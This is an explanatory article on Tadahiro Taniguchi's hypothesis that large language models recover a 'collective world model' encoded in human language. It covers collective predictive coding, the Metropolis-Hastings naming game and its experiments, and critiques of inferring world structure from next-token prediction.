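# Tadahiro Taniguchi's claim that large language models are collective world models

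## The claim and the puzzle it answers

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text, mostly by predicting how a passage continues. A model trained only on text has no sensory contact with the things the text describes. Yet it can answer questions about which of two cities lies further north, whether a sofa is likely to fit through a door, and what happens to a glass that rolls off a table onto a stone floor. Researchers disagree about where this knowledge comes from, and the collective world model hypothesis is one answer.

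Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generative Emergent Communication* that language models get their knowledge of the world from language itself. In their account, people perceive the world, act in it, and talk to each other about what they find. Over many generations, the language people form together comes to hold a model of the world that no single speaker has in full. A language model therefore doesn't have to work out the world from nothing, because by learning the patterns of text it learns "a statistical approximation of a collective world model" that already existed.

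In Taniguchi's account, human society acts as an encoder and the language model as a decoder. An encoder turns something into a code, and a decoder recovers it. Society encodes when people put what they have learned through their senses into words. The language model decodes by using those words to reconstruct a space of hidden states whose structure mirrors the structure of what people had in mind. Only the structure has to match, so the model doesn't need to have the experiences that the words came from. The claim could fail because language holds less of the world than the hypothesis needs, or because training recovers less than language holds.

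The paper is titled "Large Language Model is a Collective World Model", but its argument supports the more careful claim that a society's collective world model lies in its language, and that the LLM has a copy of uncertain quality.

Tadahiro Taniguchi, a professor of informatics at Kyoto University, came to language models from robotics. In *Creating intelligence, understanding ourselves*, Taniguchi describes a research programme that uses AI and robots to study how people form internal representations from experience and organise symbol systems in society. According to *Collective Predictive Coding and World Models in LLMs* (Taniguchi, 2026), the field aims to create a robot that develops as a child does and that acquires, invents and shares language through physical and social experience.

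That background explains why Taniguchi is not satisfied with the obvious reply to the puzzle, that people wrote the facts down and the model was trained on what they wrote. In *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, Taniguchi (2024) grants that the network's design explains how it computes, but that design does not explain why text should contain so much about the world as humans experience it. The paper cites studies in which the internal states of language models correspond to places and dates, and to the way people perceive colours. Hardly anyone writes down how similar each colour looks to every other, so if a model learns that pattern anyway, a property of language needs explaining. Taniguchi found no mathematical account of how language had acquired that property.

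### The ideas the claim draws on

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is called next-token prediction. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

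The network encodes the text so far in a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it computes the output probabilities. This hidden state is its internal representation, usually written z in this work. People and robots have internal representations too. Taniguchi notes that a child who has handled a few apples can find, without the help of words, what they have in common in colour, shape, weight, hardness and the sound they make when dropped.

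Bayesian inference is a rule for revising a belief when evidence comes in. Suppose a cook reaches into a dark bag of apples and tomatoes, 70 per cent of them apples. Before touching anything, the cook should believe with probability 0.7 that the next fruit will be an apple. This starting belief is the prior. The fruit feels soft, as do one in ten apples and six in ten tomatoes. Multiplying each prior by the chance of softness gives 0.07 for an apple and 0.18 for a tomato, so the probability of an apple drops to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18), or 28 per cent. This revised belief is the posterior. In symbols, with o for the observation and z for the hidden thing the observer wants to know, p(z | o) is proportional to p(z) × p(o | z).

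Predictive coding began as a way to compress data, as *The phantastic organ* recounts, and engineers still use it in speech analysis. Neuroscientists adopted it as a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and uses the error to correct its internal representation. Taniguchi's collective predictive coding (CPC) extends the idea from one brain to a society. Its members form a language through a shared process of inference, and the language helps each of them predict what they perceive.

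Distributional semantics is the finding that the words appearing near a word in text reflect how its meaning relates to the meanings of other words. "Tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup", "hot" and "drink", so a program that only counts neighbouring words will classify them as similar. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols come to refer to things in the world, and not only relate to other symbols. Someone who knows no Hungarian and has only a Hungarian dictionary written in Hungarian can look up word after word without learning what any of them refers to. A language model trained only on text seems to be in much the same position, and the collective world model hypothesis is partly an attempt to explain why its position is better than it looks.

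### Two meanings of "world model"

AI researchers often treat language models and world models as opposites. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) summarizes the usual view as a contrast between predicting tokens and simulating reality, but rejects it and counts language models as a special case of world models. Taniguchi and colleagues instead distinguish two meanings of "world model".

A Type 1 world model is an agent's own internal model, learned by perceiving and acting, that predicts what will happen next. A child who can catch a ball has one, learned by watching the throw, moving to where the ball will be, missing, and doing better the next time. This knowledge depends on the child's arm length and eye height, and the child could not put most of it into words. Taniguchi ties this type to the *Umwelt*, a term for the world as it appears to one creature through its own senses and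 actions. Engineers also build Type 1 models. The examples in Taniguchi's 2026 talk include robots that plug in industrial connectors by touch and robots that pack boxes.

A Type 2 world model is structured knowledge about the world and the things in it, and it need not come from any one agent's experience. For example, an encyclopedia entry on gravity gives the acceleration of a falling body near the ground as about 9.8 metres per second squared. That figure doesn't depend on the reader or their viewpoint, and reading it doesn't teach anyone to catch a ball. Taniguchi's slides refer to an earlier survey for the distinction, *World models and predictive coding for cognitive and developmental robotics*, by Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023).

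By these definitions, a language model seems unable to have either type of world model. It cannot form a Type 1 model of the physical world because it has no body to act with and no senses to perceive the results. A Type 2 model is supposed to describe the world independently of anyone's point of view, and a language model has no access to the world to check such a description. Yet it behaves as if it had a model of some kind.

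The Type 2 half of this dilemma is the weaker one. Most people who know the figure for gravity read it or heard it from a teacher rather than measuring it, so a lack of direct access cannot by itself rule out Type 2 knowledge. But human readers have dropped things and watched them fall, and they draw on that experience when they read the word "fall" in an encyclopedia. A language model has no such experience, so the dilemma reduces to the symbol grounding problem again.

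Taniguchi and colleagues try to resolve the puzzle by explaining how Type 2 knowledge arises. Each person has only a subjective, Type 1 model of the world, but communication brings the many models in a society together in language. The paper describes the resulting structure as "pseudo-objective". It is made entirely from individual viewpoints, but it works like an objective description because it does not depend on any one of them.

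Hashimoto and Taniguchi's *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of several people standing around an apple, each with a different view of it. They talk until they share the word "apple". Each person can then use the word to predict what they themselves will see, and the word links their views into one description of the object. It keeps what is useful from every side and leaves out details specific to one view, such as how the apple looks from the left. If millions of people do the same for everything they talk about, their language as a whole starts to look like Type 2 knowledge built from Type 1 models. A machine that learns the language can then draw on what all those people perceived without having perceived any of it itself.

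Taniguchi also connects the two types this way. He concedes in the talk that people who say a language model "has a world model" usually mean Type 2, but says the Type 2 model may still have a computational or logical relation to Type 1. That relation depends on human speakers and doesn't give the language model a Type 1 model of its own. A machine trained on everything ever written about catching may still be unable to do it.

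The prefix "pseudo" also reflects a limitation implied by the argument. Pooling many viewpoints removes what differs between them and keeps what they share, including shared mistakes. For most of history nearly everyone thought the sun went round the earth, and people still speak of sunrise. Taniguchi acknowledges this limit in the 2024 paper, where he describes the "world" as "the integration of our environments". A collective world model is therefore primarily a model of the world as humans experience it.

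The gravity entry does not fit the hypothesis well. The figure of 9.8 came from deliberate measurement with instruments, and pooling everyday impressions of falling would not have produced it. Taniguchi has an answer of sorts in a separate paper, published with four coauthors in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2025, which models science as a case of collective predictive coding. If that extension works, the encyclopedia is a product of the same process as the word "apple". Otherwise, a good part of what language models know got into text by a route that the hypothesis does not describe, and the simpler explanation that people wrote the facts down accounts for that part well enough.

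### From a speculation to a named hypothesis

Taniguchi's claim about language models began as a by-product of collective predictive coding (CPC), a theory of how symbols arise among agents that talk to each other. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (Taniguchi, 2023), a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, introduced the theory. A longer version went out as a preprint the same year and appeared in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* on 23 July 2024. The last of the four contributions it lists concerns language models, and Taniguchi offers that passage as "speculative thoughts". Taniguchi recommends thinking of a language model as a model of collective intelligence, not as an artificial individual, and suggests that such a model might encode more of the world's structure than any single human can. These ideas depend on CPC, and Taniguchi admits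 in the same paper that CPC itself does not yet have enough empirical evidence.

On 31 December 2024, Taniguchi and four coauthors, Ryo Ueda, Tomoaki Nakamura, Masahiro Suzuki and Akira Taniguchi, posted a preprint with the claim in its title. The abstract of that first version led with generative emergent communication rather than the claim. In this mathematical framework, a shared sign is a hidden variable that many agents infer together. The abstract presented the framework as a bridge between three fields: world models, language models and the study of how artificial agents develop their own signals.

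Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) presented the claim more cautiously in *Generative Emergent Communication*, a talk in Japan on 27 May 2025, where they phrased it as a question, "Is a Large Language Model a Collective World Model?" Their closing slide puts an "approximately equal" sign between "large language model" and "collective world model", and lists tests with robots, vision and action, as well as evaluation against human language, as future work.

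Seven weeks later, on 16 July 2025, Taniguchi and colleagues revised the preprint and reversed its order. The new abstract starts with the puzzle of knowledge without sensorimotor experience, offers the Collective World Model hypothesis as the solution, and then uses the framework to make the hypothesis precise. The two main contributions they list, the framework and its use to interpret language models, are both theoretical. The claim had gained a name and a formal framework since 2024, but the abstract reports no new experiment on a language model.

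Taniguchi had dropped the question mark from the claim by 13 January 2026, when he gave a plenary talk at a robotics and systems conference in Cancún. He still worded it carefully, saying that a language model "can be interpreted as" modelling a distribution of language that encodes what humans share, which would explain why it often appears to understand the world. He also applied the hypothesis to robotics, arguing that language can help to shape a robot's low-level internal representations and that engineers should stop treating language as an arbitrary string of tokens.

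The paper has since appeared in *Advanced Robotics*, volume 40, pages 499 to 524. This reference comes from *From joint attention to shared symbols*, a November 2026 preprint by Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa. CPC assumes that one shared sign connects the private states of many people. The preprint tries to derive that sign from something simpler, two people attending to the same object.

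## How a society could encode the world in its language

Collective predictive coding (CPC) is meant to explain how what people perceive gets into the words they share, which the collective world model hypothesis requires. In *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi (2025) describes each person learning an internal representation of the world while the group learns an external one, its language.

Suppose the people of a village gather mushrooms. Villager k looks at one, smells it and handles it, and this sensory input is the observation x_k. The villager infers an internal representation z_k from it, which might be "yellow, ridged underneath, smells of apricot". Others who examine the same mushroom form their own internal representations. The group infers a shared sign m, the word "chanterelle", from all of these representations.

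The same model also runs from the word to the senses. From the word "chanterelle", it predicts a villager's internal state, and from that state it predicts how the mushroom will look and smell. The model multiplies p(m), the general probability of the sign, by p(z_k | m, a_k) × p(x_k | z_k, a_k) for every villager, where a_k is the villager's action, such as turning the mushroom over. In this model, only m connects one villager's internal representation to another's.

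To infer m in the ordinary way, someone would need every z_k at once, and nobody has access to more than one. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, note that if two agents' brains were connected, m would be an internal state of the connected brain. Human brains aren't connected, so in CPC, the group infers m through conversation instead. Nothing in nature fixes which sound goes with which mushroom, so a group can revise its words as evidence comes in, much as a brain revises its connections.

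### Collective free energy

According to CPC, perception, learning and language change all tend to lower a single quantity, the collective free energy. In their 2025 account of the framework, Taniguchi and colleagues write it as:

F = KL[q(m | {z_k}) ‖ p(m)] + Σ_k ( E[−log p(x_k | z_k, a_k)] + KL[q(z_k | x_k, a_k) ‖ p(z_k | m, a_k)] )

Here p is the model and q stands for the beliefs that the villagers and the village reach. E is an average over those beliefs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

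The E term is one person's prediction error. It is large if the villager's internal representation predicts yellow and the mushroom in the basket is white. The KL term beside it, individual regularisation, measures how much the internal representation a person forms through the senses differs from the one the shared sign would lead them to expect. If a villager is holding something grey and slimy and the others call it a chanterelle, this term is large.

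The first term, collective regularisation, is a penalty on the sign that measures how far the group's choice for this mushroom departs from its general naming habits. If a village has one word for all mushrooms, the penalty is zero because the word never varies, but the word doesn't help anyone predict what they'll find, so the individual terms are high. With N equally common words, settling on one adds a penalty of log N, which is about 0.7 for two words and 6.9 for a thousand. A new distinction is worth making when it lowers the villagers' combined individual terms by more than it raises the penalty. Since the formula counts the penalty once and the individual terms once per person, a distinction that isn't worth making for two people may be worth making for two hundred.

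The 2025 paper also sets F equal to the divergence between q and the true posterior, which omits the term −log p({x_k} | {a_k}). This term measures how surprising everyone's observations are under the model. Leaving it out doesn't change which beliefs are best, because it doesn't depend on q. But it matters once the agents improve their models as well as their beliefs, since its value changes with what they have learned. The November 2026 preprint on joint attention by Taniguchi and colleagues includes the term.

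### The naming game

The formula describes what a group should achieve, but not how separate people could achieve it. The Metropolis-Hastings naming game provides a method for two agents. It is named after a statistical technique for sampling from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The technique repeatedly proposes a change, then accepts or rejects it with a probability chosen so that the long-run frequencies match the distribution. The game has four steps.

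1. **Perception.** Both agents look at the same object, and each infers an internal representation from its own observation.
2. **Communication.** The speaker draws a name at random, with probabilities set by its own beliefs. The listener accepts the name with probability min(1, p(z_listener | proposed sign) / p(z_listener | current sign)).
3. **Learning.** After the agents have gone through all the objects, the listener updates its knowledge of what each name stands for.
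4. **Turn-taking.** The agents swap roles and start again.

The 2025 paper misprints the acceptance rule by putting the proposed sign in both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio would then always be 1, and the listener would accept every proposal. The 2022 paper has the correct version.

For example, suppose two signs, A and B, are equally common overall. The speaker's internal representation has likelihood 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, so the speaker proposes A with probability 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The listener's representation favors B, with likelihood 0.3 under A and 0.5 under B. If the listener currently uses B and hears A, it switches with probability 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. If it currently uses A and hears B, it always switches.

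In each round, a listener using B moves to A with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and a listener using A moves to B with probability 0.25. Over many rounds, these moves balance when the listener uses A about 64 per cent of the time. A single mind with both agents' evidence would multiply the likelihoods, getting 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B, and would give A a probability of 0.18 / 0.28, also about 64 per cent. Swapping the roles gives the same answer. The listener reaches this result without learning the speaker's numbers, because the speaker's evidence determines how often it proposes each name.

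Agents can reach the right probability without agreeing on a name. If nothing else changed, each agent in the example would independently use A 64 per cent of the time, and the two would use the same name only about 54 per cent of the time. Agreement has to come from the learning step, in which each agent adjusts its categories to the names it has accepted. The mathematical support for this step is weaker. The 2025 paper claims that the game is guaranteed never to raise collective free energy on average. In the 2026 preprint, Taniguchi and colleagues limit the result to the listener's choice of word while the internal representations and category knowledge stay fixed, and they don't extend it to agents that learn as they play.

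The game also differs from older models of language formation, in which the listener guesses what the speaker meant and both then learn whether the guess was right. Players in this game get no such feedback, but they know they are looking at the same thing. Taniguchi and colleagues defend this choice with developmental research showing that infants share attention with adults before their vocabulary starts to grow quickly, and that adults rarely teach words by telling them whether their guesses are right.

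### Tests with simulated agents

Since the proof doesn't cover learning, the case for the full game depends on experiments. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues used 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a thousand of each digit. One agent saw the images upright and the other saw them rotated by 45 degrees. Neither received labels. Each agent compressed the images with its own neural network, sorted them into ten groups, and played the naming game about them. For comparison, the researchers also tested a pair that never communicated, a pair that accepted every name, and a central program with access to both agents' internal representations. They repeated the experiment with photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable.

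The 2026 preprint repeats the comparison in an artificial world of 256 objects in four categories. Each object is a point in three-dimensional space, and each agent sees a different flat, noisy projection of it. The agents first sort the objects on their own, using labels unrelated to one another's, and then play. Taniguchi and colleagues ran the experiment 16 times with different random draws.

In the table, "grouping" is the adjusted Rand index, averaged over the two agents. It compares an agent's groups with the true categories (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). "Agreement" is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often the agents use the same sign, corrected for chance.

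| Method | Digits: grouping | Digits: agreement | Fruit: grouping | Fruit: agreement | Points: grouping | Points: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Accept everything | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| No communication | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.65 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Central program | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – | 0.91 | – |

The naming game comes close to the central program in all three worlds, although its agents exchange only names. With the digits, agents that accept every name do no better than agents that never communicate, and with the fruit and the points they do clearly worse, because each adopts the other's early mistakes. So the benefit comes from listeners checking each name against their own evidence.

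Another experiment in the preprint, with camera images of ten scanned fruits and vegetables, shows the trade-off in the collective free energy. The term for signs, which has a maximum of 2.30 for ten words, was lower for agents that accepted everything than for the naming-game agents, 1.95 against 2.27. But the agents that accepted everything had higher individual regularisation, 22.84 against 21.54, and a higher total. The naming-game agents used more definite words that fitted what they saw.

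The experimenters made the task easier than the one a real community faces. They gave the agents ten signs for ten digits and four signs for four categories, so the agents never had to work out how many kinds of things there were.

### Whether people accept names this way

In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023), Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues had 20 people play the game in pairs, with partners in separate rooms. Each person sorted 15 colour patches into categories labelled A to E. The partners then took turns proposing a label for a patch and accepting or rejecting the other's proposal. Each person made 45 accept-or-reject decisions about a hard set of patches and 45 about an easy set. The researchers used each listener's own categories to calculate how likely the Metropolis-Hastings rule was to accept each label, and compared that with what the listener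 did.

The best-fitting line was actual acceptance = 0.51 × predicted acceptance + 0.48. People nearly always accepted when the rule predicted near-certain acceptance, but they still accepted about half the time when it predicted near-certain rejection. The rule predicted decisions better than four simpler models overall, but for six of the 20 participants it did not significantly beat a model with a constant acceptance rate. Participants also varied widely. In the fitted lines for the easy patches, two people followed the rule almost exactly and seven accepted practically everything.

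Taniguchi and colleagues later cite this experiment as showing that the game "effectively predicts human behavior". The data support the weaker claim that people are more willing to accept a name that fits their own categories. Predicted probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 were rare, so the experiment was a poor test of the rule's exact shape. Both partners also saw the same patches, so it couldn't show people combining different views.

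A later experiment did give the partners different views. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) paired 69 people with a computer agent. The people saw a shape's brightness, size and angle but not its colour, while the computer received only its colour and brightness values. After 200 exchanges, the computer's names matched the true categories with a score of 0.61 when it followed the naming-game rule, 0.47 when it accepted everything and 0.40 when it rejected everything. The difference between following the rule and accepting everything was not statistically significant, so the advantage of selective acceptance that is clear in the simulations remains unproven with human partners.

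### Deriving the shared sign from joint attention

In all these experiments, the researchers build the shared sign into the model from the start, whereas the 2026 preprint derives it from two people's attention to the same object.

Because both people observe the same object, their internal representations tend to be correlated. If one of them sees something yellow and ridged, the other probably smells apricot. For any pair of internal representations, Taniguchi and colleagues divide the probability of getting both from one object by the probability of getting them from two unrelated objects. The logarithm of that ratio is the strength of the connection between the two minds. This connection results from observing the same object and requires no added reward for agreeing.

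They then assume that the world consists of a finite number of kinds of thing. The joint distribution of the two people's internal representations splits into one part for each kind, and the number that labels the part can serve as the shared sign. Up to this point the derivation is exact for two people, given its assumptions. These include that the two observations are independent once the object is fixed, and that each person's expectations already match how often they encounter each kind of observation.

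The last step is an approximation because CPC treats the two internal representations as unrelated once the sign is known, and usually they aren't. Two people looking at the same chanterelle both see that it is large and has a slug on it, but the word "chanterelle" conveys neither detail. The preprint measures the shared information that the sign leaves out as the mutual information between the internal representations within a category, and CPC omits it.

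How much this matters depends on the world. It hardly matters in the world of 256 points. By the preprint's own formula for its reference model, the part left out is less than 0.1 bit per object, compared with about 1.8 bits for the category itself. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about worlds in which much of what people share lies within categories. The derivation covers only single labels. Each word added in a phrase like "a large chanterelle with a slug on it" recovers some of the loss, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that phrases recover all of it.

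It also leaves out how people come to attend to the same thing, how each knows the other is attending, and why they want to cooperate. It doesn't explain syntax, the forms of words, or how a population first came to propose and accept names.

### From a naming game to a language

The main objection to using the game as a model of language is that the two are very different. In the game, a pair of agents looks at one object and chooses among a few labels. A language has grammar, millions of speakers, and words such as "justice" and "yesterday" for things that nobody can point at. People also speak to persuade and deceive, while the speaker in the game always reports its own beliefs.

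Taniguchi's group has extended the game to more agents. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a version for any number of agents still approximates Bayesian inference of the shared sign, and tests it on artificial data and real images. In the 2026 preprint, groups of up to 16 agents talk in random pairs, which is closer to how people meet. On average, they recover the true categories better than agents that never talk. However, every agent started with labels copied from the first one, so the experiment doesn't show a larger group building a common vocabulary from nothing. The preprint also leaves open whether the connections between many pairs reduce to one shared sign.

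Signs can also be longer than a label. Taniguchi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which agents came to share sequences of words by playing the game. In *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game*, Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues (2025) have two vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, propose whole captions to each other. The listener accepts or rejects each caption using an approximate version of the same rule, then trains on the result.

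In one experiment, the two models had learned from different collections of captioned images. One described a drawing of a bee as "a white bird with flowers on it". After the game it produced "vector illustration of a honeybee", using words that appear in the other model's training data but not in its own. In a second experiment, Matsui and colleagues divided a collection so that the models had only the category "person" in common. The two models' scores, which combine how many objects a model names with how often it is right, rose from about 0.33 to 0.40 and 0.39. Models that accepted and learned from all of their partner's output stayed at or below 0.35, and a model trained on the whole collection reached 0.48.

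The game also made both models in the first experiment worse at reproducing the human captions of their original collections, though they declined less than models that accepted everything. But the models that accepted everything came closer to the wording of the human captions in the partner's collection.

The captioning game shows that selective acceptance can work with ordinary sentences. It is weaker evidence about how a language forms, because both models had already learned English from captions people wrote and were pooling two parts of that existing language.

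Taniguchi and colleagues reply that only the naming game requires a common object. In the wider framework, agents with partial views of a situation can infer a shared message that helps them coordinate, without looking at the same thing. This loosens the restriction but doesn't yet explain words like "justice".

The paper acknowledges that it is "an open question" whether real human communication can carry out this kind of inference, and that another method of distributed inference could replace the Metropolis-Hastings rule. This makes CPC difficult to refute with naming experiments. People already accept about half of the names that the rule would have them reject, but a defender of CPC can always answer that people are following another rule that achieves the same result.

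## How a language model could recover that encoding

Even if a society stores a model of its world in its language, a language model still has to recover it, and in its main training it only predicts text. Taniguchi and colleagues argue that prediction is enough. Their argument has four premises:

1. The sentences in a large collection of text are samples from a probability distribution that depends on what the members of a society have perceived and done.
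2. Next-token prediction brings the model's own distribution over sentences close to that one.
3. Language is the only route from people's internal representations to the model's, so the chain runs {z_k} → m → z_LM.
4. To model the text well, z_LM must have the same relational structure as the human representations behind the text.

Their example uses word vectors, the lists of numbers that word2vec, an older and much simpler program, learned for words. Subtracting the vector for "UK" from the vector for "London" and adding "France" gives a vector close to "Paris". In their view, this works because people relate London to the UK as they relate Paris to France, and write in ways that reflect this.

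### Whether text samples a society's experience

Taniguchi and colleagues treat a sentence about an event as a sample from q(m | {x_k}, {a_k}), the distribution of signs given everyone's perceptions and actions. They call a collection of text the "fossil record" of a society's inference about the world.

But one person usually writes each sentence from their own experience, which changes the statistics. In the earlier naming-game example, the first agent's evidence alone gave sign A a probability of 75 per cent, and the second agent's gave it 37.5 per cent. If each agent wrote down its own view, A would make up about 56 per cent of their text, whereas pooling their evidence gives 64 per cent. So text samples the collective view only if people have pooled their evidence before they write. Otherwise it is a mixture of individual reports in a shared vocabulary, and the language model has to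 do some of the pooling that the hypothesis attributes to society.

The formula also does not account for novels, lies or copying. A novelist describes events that nobody perceived, and a press release that a hundred websites reprint counts as a hundred samples.

Text written by language models is a newer problem. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors in their detectors. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranged from 11.6 per cent on the sites most central to the web's network of links to 27.5 per cent on the least central.

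These figures include human writing that a model edited, so the share of words that machines wrote may be much lower. Still, a wholly machine-written page is a sample from an earlier language model, so it reflects people's experience only indirectly.

### Whether text is the only route

The claim that training approximates the distribution of text is the safest of the four. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Some researchers think no further explanation is needed. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in defining language as everything that people say and write. On this view, a model learns how often expressions occur and how they relate to each other, and we can explain its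 success without hidden human states.

Language is the only route for models trained purely on text, but many current models also learn from other sources. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) includes several vision-language models in its comparisons, such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and on tasks where a program can check the result. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs even if no person has ever written them down.

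The abilities of such systems are therefore poor evidence for the hypothesis, unless someone can show that text alone would have produced them.

### Why good prediction doesn't guarantee matching structure

The weakest step is the last one. Taniguchi and colleagues infer the matching structure from the claim that language is the "sole informational bottleneck" between people and the model. But a bottleneck only limits what gets through. For the chain {z_k} → m → z_LM, a basic theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality gives:

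I({z_k}; z_LM) ≤ I({z_k}; m)

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable contains about another. The model's hidden state can't contain more information about people's internal representations than the text does, but it may contain much less. A program that stored every possible sentence with its probability would model the text perfectly without representing any relations between concepts.

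Real networks are too small to do that, so they have to compress the text, and one good way is to reuse the regularities that produced it. That makes some matching structure likely, but it doesn't determine the geometry. A typical network scores each token by multiplying each number in its hidden state by the matching number in that token's vector and adding up the results. If you double the first number in every hidden state and halve the first number in every token's vector, every prediction stays the same. But the distances between hidden states change, and this can alter which of two concepts is closer to a third.

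Nissani (2025) takes the point further in *Large Language Models Understanding* with a thought experiment the paper calls an "ambiguity barrier". Two communities live in worlds so different that they share no concepts. They have the same number of concepts and one word for each, and by coincidence the words follow each other with the same probabilities in both languages. Since the choice of words is arbitrary, the second community could use the first one's vocabulary. Their texts would then have identical statistics, and a model trained on them couldn't determine which world the words were about.

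This is a problem mainly for reference, the link from words to things. Consistent relabelling doesn't change the relations between concepts, which are all that Taniguchi claims to recover. The problem would extend to those relations if the two communities organised their concepts differently, but Nissani asserts that such a coincidence is possible without constructing an example. Nissani also leaves out synonyms and words with several meanings, and accepts that the coincidence may be extremely improbable.

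### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, offer an experimental case of good prediction without the right structure. They simulated the orbits of planets in ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It did so almost perfectly in systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.)

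They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network's outputs instead fitted formulas such as cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and the best formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

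Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar gap. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right, which is all that predicting legal moves requires.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up of the orbit experiment. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. When the network was given a long stretch of past positions, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When it was given only the most recent positions, its hidden states came to represent Newtonian forces.

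The same kind of data thus led to two different internal models, depending on how much of the past the network was given. This counts against inferring that a network's internal structure matches that of the world because it predicts well. The result is weaker evidence about language models, because their training data can include textbooks that state Newton's law.

### When text does pin down hidden concepts

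There are conditions under which prediction does recover what lies behind the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or gender, generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that a model which predicts the next token correctly must then have a hidden state of roughly this form:

z_LM(x) ≈ A · [log p(c_i | x)] + b

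Here x is the text so far, and each c_i is one possible combination of concept values. The brackets contain the log-probability of every combination given the text, A is a fixed matrix of weights, and b is a fixed list of numbers. The hidden state is therefore a weighted sum of these log-probabilities, which are higher for combinations that the text supports more strongly.

The approximation needs several assumptions:

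- The tokens' vectors must point in enough different directions to span the whole hidden space.
- The text and the next token together must leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- Replacing one token with another must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly, whether or not the rest of the text is taken into account.
- Training must have had enough data, and a flexible enough network, to reach the true probabilities.

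Near-certainty about the concepts is a strong assumption. "That went well" may be sincere or sarcastic, and the next word often won't show which. Liu and colleagues roughly checked the assumption with 27 concepts in real models, using a measure of remaining doubt that should be close to 0. Only one input in twenty scored below about 0.75. The measure probably overstates the doubt, because it treats concepts as mutually exclusive when several can apply at once, but the results still don't support the assumption.

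The matrix A can also lose information. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, while the hidden state of the largest version of Meta's Llama-2 language model has 8,192 numbers. Quite different beliefs about the concepts could therefore produce the same hidden state.

The theorem's predictions are better supported than its assumptions. In several families of language models, Liu and colleagues measured how the hidden state shifts when one concept changes, and separately trained a classifier to detect that concept. The shift aligned with the classifier for the same concept and much less with those for different concepts, even when they used separate word pairs for each step. But most of the 27 concepts, such as singular and plural, concern grammar, word formation or translation, and only about five, including country and capital, are about the world.

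In an appendix, they reach Taniguchi's conclusion, that language models mimic the human world model and not the world itself, by a different argument. They cite an estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses, while their behaviour conveys only about ten, so text reflects a highly compressed version of the world. This argument is separate from the theorem, which concerns whatever concepts generated the text and would hold equally well if these were facts about the world that people merely passed on.

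### Maps and calendars inside language models

The best-known evidence that language models recover structure comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama-2 models, which were trained on text, the names of places, people, works and news events, and recorded the hidden state at the end of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum that estimates the latitude and longitude, or the date, from the hidden state. They tested the probe on names they had not used to fit it.

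A probe could succeed even if the model had no map, because the hidden state might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn where each country lies. So they also tested the probe on whole countries, states, decades and so on that they had left out while fitting it. For each name, the error in the table is the share of other names that the probe puts closer to that name's correct location or date than it puts the name itself. Random guessing would give 0.5.

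| Names of | Number of names | R² | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
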